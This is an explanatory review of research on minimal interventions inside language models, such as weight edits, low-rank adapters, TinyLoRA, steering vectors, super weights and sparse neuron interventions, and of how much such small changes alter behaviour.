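# Minimal interventions on the internals of language models: how small a change alters behaviour, and how predictable the result is

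## What counts as a small intervention on a model?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It combines the text it receives with a very large set of stored numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. People usually change what a model does by changing what they type into it. Anyone with access to its internals can do so more directly, by altering some of the weights or some of the intermediate numbers the program computes as it runs. Any deliberate change of either sort is an intervention. A change to the weights is called a weight edit, and it lasts until someone reverses it. Steering changes the intermediate numbers instead, and lasts only while the extra step that causes the change stays in place.

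Researchers intervene on a model to correct a stored fact, improve its arithmetic, make it refuse more or fewer requests, or find out what its parts do. Many of these interventions look tiny beside a model with billions of weights. For example, one adapter for arithmetic consists of 13 trained numbers. But whether an intervention counts as small depends on how its size is measured, and the common measures can rank the same two interventions in opposite orders.

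### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with about eight billion weights, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block, or MLP, processes each token separately. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus all the updates so far, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

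An activation is any number that the model computes for a particular input, so it can change from one text to the next while the weights stay the same. A neuron is one unit in the middle of an MLP. Its incoming weights determine how strongly it responds to the residual stream. That response multiplies a fixed column of outgoing weights, and the result is added back into the stream. Raising one neuron's activation therefore moves the residual stream along a single line.

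That line is an example of a direction. A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of proportions among the entries. Much work on interventions relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode concepts such as sentiment, or the language of a text, as directions. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering belongs beside fine-tuning and prompting as a way of adapting models. Its argument needs only a weaker claim than the hypothesis, namely that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for steering to work in practice.

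### Changing the weights

Most weight edits come from further training, called fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example texts and adjust the weights in small steps to make each token of an example more probable given the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a rule or a second model scores them, and training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. The score can be very simple. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) used a two-valued reward that depended on whether the model's solution to a mathematics problem contained the correct final answer.

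Either method can adjust every weight in the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper arrangement, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the new matrix is

W' = W + AB

where A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The number r caps the rank of the change, that is, the number of independent directions in which it can push the layer's output. If r is 1, A is a single column and B a single row, and their product is a rank-one update. One of the two factors starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. Afterwards a developer can add AB into W once and for all, and the model runs exactly as fast as before. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues applied adapters of rank 4 to two of the attention matrices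 in each layer. The saved adapter took up 35 megabytes, against 350 gigabytes for the whole model.

### Changing the activations

The commonest form of steering adds one fixed vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer. Researchers often build that vector from contrasting examples. In the version that Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used, each example is a prompt with two opposite answers, one showing the behaviour of interest and one showing its reverse. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations that the two produce:

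v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the residual stream at the answer's position for the two versions of example i, and N is the number of examples. Raj used 900 examples for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. While the model runs, the program replaces the residual stream x with x + αv, where α sets the strength of the change and a negative α reverses its direction.

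A steering vector can also come from training. Sinii and colleagues added a trainable vector at the end of every layer, froze the original weights, and trained the vectors with reinforcement learning. *Label-free steering* (2026) applies the same idea to about 100,000 numbers, but needs no answer key because it rewards answers that agree with the majority of the model's own attempts. This kind of work could be called either steering or fine-tuning.

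### Where weight edits and steering coincide

A linear layer takes an input h and computes Wh + b, where b is a constant vector, the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write fine-tuning, LoRA and steering as cases of one formula:

output = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

The multipliers m₁ and m₂ set the strength. Standard LoRA changes only W, a steering vector changes only b, and ordinary fine-tuning may change both. Adding a vector v to the layer's output at every token has the same effect as replacing b with b + v.

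A vector added only at some tokens, such as those of the answer, is not equivalent to a change in bias, because a bias acts on every token. The layer also needs a bias term, which many models lack in the relevant places. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) points out that the matrix W cannot absorb a constant offset, because W's contribution depends on the input. Editing W can, however, erase a direction. If d is a vector of length 1, the edit W' = W − ddᵀW stops the layer from writing anything along d, and this is also a rank-one update.

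A rank-one LoRA adapter falls between a constant offset and a full retraining of the matrix. With an adapter made of a column a and a row c, the layer maps an input h to Wh + a(c·h), where W is the original matrix and c·h is a single number. The adapter always adds the same direction, a, in an amount that depends on the input. If c·h were the same for every token, the adapter would be a steering vector. At rank r, the addition depends on the input only through r such numbers, and *SOS-LoRA* (2026) concludes that two inputs with the same r numbers receive the same addition, however much they otherwise differ.

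Trained adapters sometimes come close to this simplest case even when their rank allows much more. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters on single layers of Google's Gemma 3 12B. For an adapter trained to choose consistently between risky and safe options, they recorded the vector it added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of the 40 vectors lay along one line. A fixed vector extracted from an adapter produced the trained behaviour less dependably than the adapter did, but a steering vector trained from scratch matched or beat the adapter on every task where the adapter had generalised. Each of these tasks depends on a single concept, which is where a single direction is most likely to work, so the result may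 not carry over to adapters trained on broad data.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out how far steering corresponds to weight editing in general. They allow steering to add a learned function of the activation as well as a fixed vector. For changes so small that their squares are negligible, shifting an MLP's input affects its output through the same terms as editing its weights, except that no term matches an edit to the MLP's last matrix. Steering after the MLP supplies that term.

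Editing weights and steering also have larger structural differences. A simplified layer computes x + F(x), where x is the incoming residual stream and F(x) is the MLP's output. Editing the MLP's last matrix changes only F(x), whereas steering at the end of the layer acts on the sum, so it cannot treat x and F(x) differently. Each method can therefore produce functions that the other cannot.

### Measures of size

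The most obvious way to measure an intervention's size is to count the numbers trained or the components changed. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) compares two interventions on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide. Adding a separate steering vector at every layer and every token of a 19-token prompt requires 1,459,200 numbers, while scaling the existing activation at each of those places by its own multiplier requires 912. The second intervention has 1,600 times fewer parameters, but both can affect all 48 layers and all 19 tokens. The number of layers and tokens affected is therefore a separate measure of size. By that measure, even an edit to a single weight is broad, because it applies to every token of every text the edited model processes.

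Rank is another measure, and it can differ from the counts even within a single weight matrix. The table uses a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a natural size in a model as wide as Llama 3.1 8B.

| Change | Numbers to choose | Matrix entries altered | Rank of the matrix change | What the output gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change one entry | 1 | 1 | 1 | One coordinate moves, in proportion to one input |
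| Add the same number to every diagonal entry | 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 | A scaled copy of the whole input |
| Add a steering vector, stored as a bias | 4,096 | 0 | 0 | The same vector for every token |
| Add a rank-one LoRA adapter | 8,192 | up to 16,777,216 | 1 | One direction, in an amount that depends on the input |
| Retrain the whole matrix | 16,777,216 | up to 16,777,216 | up to 4,096 | Any linear function of the input |

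The rank-one adapter has about 0.05% as many numbers as the matrix but can still alter every entry in it. The diagonal change has the highest possible rank with only one free number. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning also produces full-rank updates, even though it leaves most entries of each matrix practically untouched. Rank also describes only one matrix at a time. LoRA at rank one still trains at least three million numbers in Llama 3 8B because it attaches an adapter to each of many matrices in every layer, as *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) points out.

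Storage in bits is the count of numbers multiplied by the bits used for each. At 16 bits per number, the rank-one adapter in the table needs 16 kilobytes. Storage measures the length of the description needed by someone who already has the original model and the method for applying the change, and a large change can still have a short description.

Counts, ranks and bits all leave out magnitude. A rank-one update multiplied by a thousand still has rank one and still takes 8,192 numbers to specify. The length of a matrix change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, does measure magnitude. Raising all 16.8 million entries by 0.001 and raising a single entry by 4.1 both give a rank-one change of length 4.1.

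The length of an added vector means little unless it is compared with the typical length of the residual stream, which varies with depth and between models. The same α can be a small change at one layer and a large one at another. Raj therefore divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the stream at that layer. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar scale. Its method changes one of the 294,912 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B, a model from Alibaba. This is the smallest possible activation change by neuron count, but at a dose of 0.3 the neuron adds to every token a vector 30% as long as the typical residual stream.

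In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used a stricter standard, the distance the activation moves when the model switches tasks naturally. In the two settings they selected, one with a Qwen model and one with a Llama model, effective steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change, and vectors of natural length had little effect.

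All these measures concern the change itself. KL divergence concerns its result: how far the changed model's output probabilities lie from the original's. Suppose that after some prompt only two next tokens are possible. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the changed model gives 0.6 and 0.4. Then

KL(original‖changed) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23 nats

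A nat is the unit used with the natural logarithm, and a value of zero would mean the probabilities are identical. The same token is most likely in both models, so a program that always picks the top token would print the same word, while one that samples would print the other word four times as often as before. The value depends on the order of the two models, and KL(changed‖original), the version that Stoehr and colleagues use, is about 0.31 for the same numbers.

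Describing a whole model requires averaging such values over many texts, and the average depends on the texts chosen. A change that drastically affects one rare prompt can have an average near zero. KL divergence also includes both wanted and unwanted changes, and a successful intervention has to change some probabilities. Experiments are needed to determine which of these measures best predicts what a fine-tuned model forgets.

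### Three questions about any intervention

An intervention that is small on any of these scales may still be ineffective or harmful. Researchers have begun to state effectiveness and harmlessness as requirements separate from size. Stoehr and colleagues train their interventions with separate terms for effectiveness, faithfulness to the original model's other outputs, and minimality. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) separately specifies the target behaviour, the number of variables used, the preservation of unrelated behaviour, and the "energy" of the intervention.

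Any intervention, whatever its size, raises three questions: whether it produces the target behaviour, whether it leaves the model's other behaviour and abilities unchanged, and whether someone could have predicted both results before running the changed model on new inputs. Raj's procedure tests the third in a limited way. It selects the layer and strength on one set of data, fixes them, and then measures both the target behaviour and the model's general abilities on separate examples.

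## What are the smallest changes known to alter behaviour?

Measured by how many numbers someone has to choose, the smallest interventions known to alter a language model's behaviour involve just one. Setting one of Mistral 7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero can reduce the model to guessing. Training one number can raise another model's score on school mathematics by about four points. Like any weight edit, both changes affect every token the model processes, and the trained number also shifts billions of weights at once.

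### Thirteen numbers for mathematics

The 13-number adapter for arithmetic comes from TinyLoRA, a method that Morris and colleagues designed to make adapters smaller than ordinary LoRA allows. Even at rank one, LoRA has to learn a full column and a full row for every matrix it adapts. TinyLoRA instead reuses directions already in the matrix.

It finds them by singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix W into a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece measures how far the input points in one direction, multiplies that measurement by a fixed factor, and writes the result along one direction of the output. TinyLoRA keeps the r pieces with the largest factors. The input directions form the columns of a matrix V, the factors lie on the diagonal of a matrix Σ, and the output directions form the columns of a matrix U. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, freezes all three and trains a small r × r matrix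 between them, which takes r² numbers. TinyLoRA replaces even this small matrix with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices, P₁ to Pᵤ, and trains only the coefficients v₁ to vᵤ:

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The main experiments used r = 2, so for an input h, Vᵀh is a pair of numbers. The matrix in brackets mixes the pair, Σ rescales it, and U maps it onto two directions in the output. The change to W therefore has a rank of at most two, and it can only re-route signals from W's strongest input directions to its strongest output directions. If u is 1, the pattern of mixing is chosen at random before training, and training sets only its strength and sign.

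A transformer layer typically contains seven matrices that an adapter can change, four in the attention block and three in the MLP. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 28 layers, therefore has 196 such matrices, and even one coefficient per matrix (u = 1) would require 196 numbers. TinyLoRA uses fewer through weight sharing, in which several matrices use the same coefficients but each combines them with its own U, Σ and V. With 13 numbers for 196 matrices, about 15 matrices share each number. If all the matrices share one coefficient, a single number controls the whole update. In tests on smaller models, Morris and colleagues found it better to reduce each matrix to one number of its own before sharing numbers between matrices.

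At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers occupy 26 bytes. A recipient who already has the model can recompute U, Σ and V from W and regenerate the random matrices from an agreed seed, so nothing else has to be sent.

Morris and colleagues trained the adapter by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. The model made four attempts at each problem, and they rewarded each attempt whose final answer exactly matched the correct one. For each adapter size, they tried seven learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the numbers, and kept the best, averaging over three runs. The model solved 76% of the test problems before this training, 91% with 13 trained numbers and 95% with 120.

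Supervised training on example solutions was much less effective with the same adapters, reaching 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. It worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues suggest that a right-or-wrong reward gives the model less to store than a worked solution does. However, the two methods also used text from different sources. The supervised runs used solutions the model had not written, and Morris and colleagues note that supervised training on the model's own outputs might give different results.

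### What the 13 numbers are worth

The count of 13 describes the training and is a poor guide to how much of the model changes. The adapted model differs from the original in nearly every entry of all 196 matrices. The edit may even alter more weights than full reinforcement learning, which tends to leave most entries practically unchanged.

The size of the gain is also less certain than the rise from 76% to 91% suggests. In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues trained on harder problems and tested on six benchmarks. They took the scores for the untrained model and for full training from another group's earlier work. All figures are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

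| Benchmark | Untrained | 13 numbers | 196 numbers | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

Here the untrained model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K, which leaves a gain of only 3.6 points. The 76% starting score in the first experiment equals the same source's score for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The 76% may be a mistake, or the testing conditions may have differed. In another experiment, Morris and colleagues report that the 3B model improved by more than ten points to 70%, so it must have started below 60% there, not at 76%. Untrained scores evidently depend a good deal on how the prompt asks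 for the answer and how the scoring program finds it in the output. Under a strict format, a model would gain points just by learning to present its answers in the expected form, and this may explain some of the 15-point gain.

The 95% figure has a similar problem. Morris and colleagues describe it in one place as the accuracy with 120 numbers, in another as the share of the total gain that 120 numbers recover, and in their introduction as the accuracy with 10,000 numbers.

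The harder benchmarks are better evidence, because a good model has little room to improve on GSM8K. Training 13 numbers raises the average score by about two thirds as much as full training does, and training 196 raises it by 87% as much. However, nearly two thirds of the 13-number gain comes from AIME and AMC, competition exams with only 30 and 40 problems, and the gain on AIME amounts to about four more problems solved. On Minerva Math, training 13 numbers produces almost no gain, while training 196 produces most of the gain from full training.

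The result also depends on the model. Qwen models need about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models to reach the same performance. The newer Qwen3-8B scored 94.7% on GSM8K with 13 trained numbers and about 82% with one, some five points above its untrained score. Llama barely improved with fewer than five numbers and needed about 500 to reach 85%. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's original training may have included similar problems. If so, the 13 numbers may mostly have made existing solutions easier to reach.

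Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to come within 5% of their fully trained performance, and the smallest adapters improved only the larger models. Morris and colleagues expect that training a handful of numbers could adapt models with trillions of weights to many tasks. So far they have tested only mathematics, on far smaller models.

### One direction in every matrix

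Supervised training can also succeed with a low-rank update if the update has more trainable parameters. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-one adapter on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 solutions with written-out reasoning from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapter covers seven matrices in each of 64 layers, 448 in all. It has less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, which is still several million.

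The adapter raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 23.3% to 50.0%, compared with 60.0% when Ward and colleagues trained every weight on the same data. On MATH500, it raised accuracy from 83.4% to 91.0%, compared with 92.2% for full training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, it raised accuracy from 49.0% to 58.1%, compared with 59.1%. These increases are 73%, 86% and 90% of the gains from full training. The 73% figure is the least precise because it is based on only 30 problems, and one more correct answer would have raised it to 82%.

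A rank-one adapter computes only one number per matrix, so 448 numbers determine this adapter's entire effect at a given token. Ward and colleagues looked at which texts made these numbers large. The numbers responded to mathematical symbols and phrases typical of reasoning more often than ordinary neurons in the same model did, and one responded consistently to the word "Wait".

An adapter can have rank one in every matrix and still depend on many matrices acting together. When Ward and colleagues removed all the attention parts of the adapter, the model got worse but still outperformed the original, whereas removing all the MLP parts put it below the original on one of the three benchmarks. Steering the model with individual directions from the adapter gave no clear result. Noticeable effects required more than 50 times the normal activation, and at that strength the model tended to backtrack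 repeatedly in its reasoning. Rank-one changes at far fewer places can rewrite a stored fact or make a model misbehave broadly, and the main issue with those changes is their side effects.

### Single weights that break a model

A model has a few individual weights that it cannot work without. Mengxia Yu and colleagues discovered these weights and named them super weights, according to *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026). They are in the last matrix of an MLP, where each weight scales one neuron's contribution to one coordinate of the residual stream. A super weight helps produce an exceptionally large value at its coordinate, and later layers depend on that value.

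Yu and colleagues located super weights by running a single input through a model and looking for activation spikes. To test whether the positions depend on the input, Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B, a model with 1.3 billion weights. The same nine positions produced the largest spikes in every passage.

In five models, Subramanian and colleagues then zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. They measured perplexity on ordinary text and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions where guessing scores about 25%.

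| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before and after | ARC-Easy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8.08, infinite | 80.3%, 25.6% |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09, 47,951 | 60.6%, 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59, 42,024 | 73.3%, 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44, infinite | 80.8%, 25.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48, 3,543 | 81.9%, 34.3% |

Only Mistral 7B lost its abilities when a single weight was removed. OLMo-7B kept much of its accuracy even though its perplexity rose by a factor of more than 4,000. The accuracy test only requires a model to give the correct answer the highest probability among four fixed options, and a model that can no longer write sensible text may still rank those options well.

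In the same study, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in each of five further models, including Gemma 2 9B and three newer Llama models. Neither perplexity nor accuracy changed noticeably. They conclude that not every model suffers this kind of collapse, but they chose the weights by magnitude rather than by activation spikes, so the five models may well have super weights in other positions. The test does show that a large weight need not be critical. Qwen2.5-1.5B works just as well without its largest weights, even though they are bigger than those in OLMo-1B.

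Removing a super weight destroys nearly all of a model's abilities, and the person who removes it can't choose what the model does instead.

### Training only the most important weights

Training only the few weights that matter most can damage a model. Subramanian and colleagues froze all of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B except the 100 to 8,192 weights they ranked highest, then trained those on ARC-Easy questions by supervised learning. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 26%, the level of guessing, at every size they tried. Also training each selected weight's immediate neighbours in the matrix, up to 36,864 weights in total, made no difference. The models fitted the training questions increasingly well, but their perplexity on other text rose dramatically.

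For comparison, training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices of OLMo-1B, excluding the super weights, gave 64.2%, slightly above the untrained model's 60.7%. Changing only a few thousand scattered weights therefore does not in itself ruin performance. A rank-8 LoRA adapter on those matrices gave 68.8%.

The comparison with random weights was run only once, and results vary between runs. LoRA adapters on the attention matrices scored 66.9% in one experiment but averaged 62.9% over ten runs in another. A gain of 3.5 points is within that variation, but a fall to 25% is not.

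The collapse may also be due more to the training procedure than to the weights. All the runs used the same learning rate, and on OLMo-1B the selected weights changed by 8% on average and by as much as 31%. These changes are large for weights that amplify a signal the whole model depends on, and a lower learning rate might have prevented the collapse. Morris and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each adapter size because the best rate changes with size.

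It is also unclear how many of the trained weights were super weights. Subramanian and colleagues describe selecting weights by magnitude in one place and by activation spikes in another. Only 58 positions in OLMo-1B ever produced one of the largest spikes, so even the smallest set of weights they trained, which had 100, must have included weights at other positions. None of these experiments trained only the one or two weights whose removal ruins a model.

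Subramanian and colleagues contrast their result with TinyLoRA, in which training 13 numbers works because fixed matrices spread each one over whole layers in a coordinated pattern. Their own random selection lacked this coordination and still did not collapse, so coordination cannot be the whole explanation. The two studies also differ in model, task and training method.

### One vector at one layer

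Steering offers more control than removing a weight, and it too can work with very few numbers. In many chat models, for example, refusal of harmful requests depends largely on one direction in the residual stream.

How much a single vector can change behaviour varies greatly from task to task. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* on 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, translating a word into French, or picking the fruit from a list of three words. The prompt contained only the input, with no instruction or examples, so a successful intervention had to supply the task. The low starting scores below are therefore due more to the lack of instructions than to gaps in the model's knowledge.

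Their baseline was the function vector, a kind of steering vector introduced by Eric Todd and colleagues. Researchers build one by averaging the outputs of the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) that contribute most when a model picks up tasks from examples. They then add the vector to the residual stream at one layer. In Llama 3.2 3B, adding a function vector a third of the way through the model raised average accuracy from 2% to 36% on the six tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. With the best layer for each task, the average was 57%, but individual tasks ranged from 0% to 92%. The corresponding average in Qwen3 8B was 33%, with a range from 0% to 97%.

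### A few dozen neurons across many layers

Distributed Sparse Interventions, a method proposed by Ernst and colleagues, limits the number of neurons it changes instead of confining the changes to a single layer. A "neuron" here is one of the numbers that an attention head produces, not a unit of the MLP, though changing either has the same kind of effect on the residual stream. Llama 3.2 3B has 86,016 of these neurons and Qwen3 8B has 147,456. The method changes them only at the last token of the prompt.

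The method first runs the model on prompts with ten worked examples and on prompts with none, and records the average difference in each neuron's value. To estimate how much adding each difference would raise the correct answer's score, it multiplies the difference by a gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as the neuron's value changes. Ordinary gradients are unreliable in deep networks, so the method corrects them for the nonlinear parts of the transformer. The neurons with the largest estimated effects form the starting set.

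These estimates treat each neuron as if it acted alone, but interventions interact. Ernst and colleagues give the example of a model that computes x² by multiplying two copies of x. When x = 1, adding 1 before the copying raises the output from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. Adding 1 to just one copy raises it to 2, a gain of 1. Doing both gives 2 × 3 = 6, a gain of 5, although the separate gains sum to 4. Real models show similar effects. For the translation task in Llama 3.2 3B, some of the 16 neurons with the highest estimated effects lowered the correct answer's score.

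The method therefore refines the set in up to 50 steps. At each step it reassesses the neurons with the current changes in place, and adjusts which neurons are in the set and how strongly to change each one. The set never exceeds the permitted number of neurons. The method repeats the search from ten different starting points to avoid settling too early on a poor set.

Intervening on 64 neurons, less than 0.1% of the total in each model, gave an average accuracy on new inputs of between 86% and 98% across three models and both kinds of task. In Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy on the six tasks was 89%, compared with 57% for the best function vectors. Using 3,072 neurons, as many as the residual stream has entries, added only one more point. Many tasks needed just 4 to 32 neurons, and the results often matched those from a prompt with ten worked examples. An answer counted as correct if its first token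 was correct.

Ernst and colleagues present this as evidence that dense steering vectors, which change thousands of numbers at once, are unnecessary. However, the two methods differ in more than the number of neurons they change. A function vector is an average of recorded activations, whereas their method searches for changes that make the correct answer likely. Without the refinement steps, changing 64 neurons scored 66% on the six Llama tasks, much closer to the function vector's 57%. Much of the advantage thus seems to come from optimisation, and a similarly optimised dense vector would have been a fairer comparison. Their method also limits only how many neurons change, not how much each one changes.

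Small sets of neurons worked much better when spread over many layers than when kept in one, though sets of 64 or more could also be effective in a single layer. Changing fewer neurons can therefore require changing more layers.

Steering open-ended writing requires changing more neurons than steering one-word answers. Ernst and colleagues also applied the method to AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must work a given concept into its reply while still following the instruction and writing fluently. They tested 500 concepts in each of two Gemma 2 models. The method matched recent dense steering methods when it could change as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, and still did with 1,024. With 64 neurons it scored lower, but about as well as simpler dense methods.

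Some of the selected neurons are shared across concepts. In the 9B model, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the 150 successful 256-neuron sets, although the concepts ranged from grammatical patterns to subject matter. Ernst and colleagues suggest that these neurons support a process involved in expressing any concept. Steering can also work through a single MLP neuron, as with the social-stance neuron in Qwen3.5-4B, but the result then depends heavily on steering strength.

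### Earlier searches for sparse changes

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, trained a mask to select which units to change, favouring small sets. Changing about 5 of the 1,300 units in an LSTM flipped its choice in 89% to 96% of cases. An LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. This one had less than 1% of the number of units that Ernst and colleagues searched in Qwen3 8B, so the result does not show how sparse an intervention on a transformer can be.

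Stoehr and colleagues had a similar aim in their work on GPT-2 models, but restricted the kind of change instead of fixing the number of units in advance. Their method, activation scaling, replaces an activation vector h with h(1 + βα), where training sets a separate α for each place in the model and β controls the overall strength. With β at 1, an α of 0.5 makes the vector 1.5 times as long, and an α of −2 reverses it. The method can strengthen, weaken or reverse what the model already computes at a given place, but cannot add a new direction.

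The intervention was tested on two artificial tasks. In one, the prompt gives a false capital for a country and then asks for the capital. In the other, the prompt is a sentence that mentions two names and stops just before one of them should be repeated. To count as effective, the intervention had to make the correct word more likely than the wrong one when β is 1, and less likely when β is −1.

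Scaling was about as effective as adding a separately trained vector at every place, and disturbed other words about as little. The added vectors did better on the training prompts, but their performance dropped more on new ones, probably because they had far more parameters to fit accidental details. When Stoehr and colleagues trained the vectors several times, the directions differed each time, but the places where activations grew or shrank were more consistent. The place of the intervention seems to have mattered more on these tasks than its exact direction.

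A fixed set of multipliers works only for prompts of one length, because each multiplier belongs to a particular token position. Stoehr and colleagues removed this limit in a variant that computes each multiplier from the activation. Both tasks still require only a choice between two known words.

The table sets the count of numbers changed or trained in each case beside the extent of the model that they affect.

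| Case | What is changed | Size by count | Size by reach | Effect | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLoRA, Morris and colleagues | Shared coefficients of a weight update | 13 numbers | 196 matrices, every token | GSM8K from 76% to 91%; six-benchmark average from 40.3% to 50.1% | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Rank-one adapter, Ward and colleagues | One added direction per matrix | Several million numbers | 448 matrices, every token | 73% to 90% of the gain from full training | Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
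| Super weight removal, Subramanian and colleagues | One weight, set to zero | 1 number | One matrix entry, every token | ARC-Easy from 80.3% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing | Mistral 7B |
| Training top-ranked weights only, Subramanian and colleagues | Selected weights | 100 numbers | Scattered matrix entries, every token | ARC-Easy from 60.7% to 25.3% | OLMo-1B |
| Function vector, Ernst and colleagues | Residual stream | 3,072 numbers | One layer | Average on six tasks from 2% to 57%, with the best layer for each | Llama 3.2 3B |
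| Distributed Sparse Interventions, Ernst and colleagues | Outputs of attention heads | 64 numbers | Many layers, last token of the prompt | Average on the same six tasks from 2% to 89% | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Activation scaling, Stoehr and colleagues | Lengths and signs of activation vectors | 912 numbers | 48 layers, 19 tokens | Switches the model's choice between two names | GPT-2 XL |
| Masking, De Cao and colleagues | Individual units | About 5 numbers | About 0.4% of units | Flips the model's choice in 89% to 96% of cases | An LSTM |

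## Why can so small a change have so large an effect?

A small change can have a large effect because nearly everything the changed model does comes from the original model. The 13 numbers in TinyLoRA's best-known adapter hold 208 bits, far too few to store the solutions to GSM8K's 7,500 training problems or a general method for solving word problems. Training can only pick one of the 2²⁰⁸ models that those numbers can produce from the original weights.

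This does not show whether the original model could already solve the problems. It also does not explain how so few numbers can specify a useful change to billions of weights, or why most changes of similar size do almost nothing.

### Selecting an ability the model already has

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model's weights already contain the knowledge GSM8K requires, and that training changes only the style of the answers. For example, teaching a model to write longer solutions is known to improve performance on mathematics, and may require training only a few parameters.

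Repeated sampling can test this idea. A model that fails a problem when it picks the most probable token at every step may still solve it on some random attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. With 64 random attempts per problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once. On these problems, training made rare successes common. The test may overstate the original model's ability somewhat, because faulty reasoning sometimes leads to a correct final answer.

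In the same study, training continued for 2,000 steps after progress had apparently stopped, and accuracy under lenient scoring rose from 30% to 41%. The study concludes that short reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing ability, while longer training can add a modest amount of reasoning. Better formatting cannot easily explain this rise, but the original model may already have produced the extra solutions occasionally.

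Researchers often examine this question with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@64 of about 73%. Training that only makes existing solutions more probable should therefore raise pass@1 much more than pass@64. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), several studies found that reinforcement learning often lowers pass@k, while others found that it raises pass@k substantially and concluded that training creates new combinations of skills.

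*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports the selection account. In that study, a rank-32 adapter was trained on only 100 randomly chosen problems to imitate the output probabilities of a model already trained with reinforcement learning. The adapter matched that model's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 in all four pairs of models tested. One hundred problems seem too few to teach mathematics from scratch. The study also found that reinforcement learning changes the model's choice of token at only a few positions. Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, so a different choice at one position can redirect the rest of a solution.

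### Why rewards might need less storage than demonstrations

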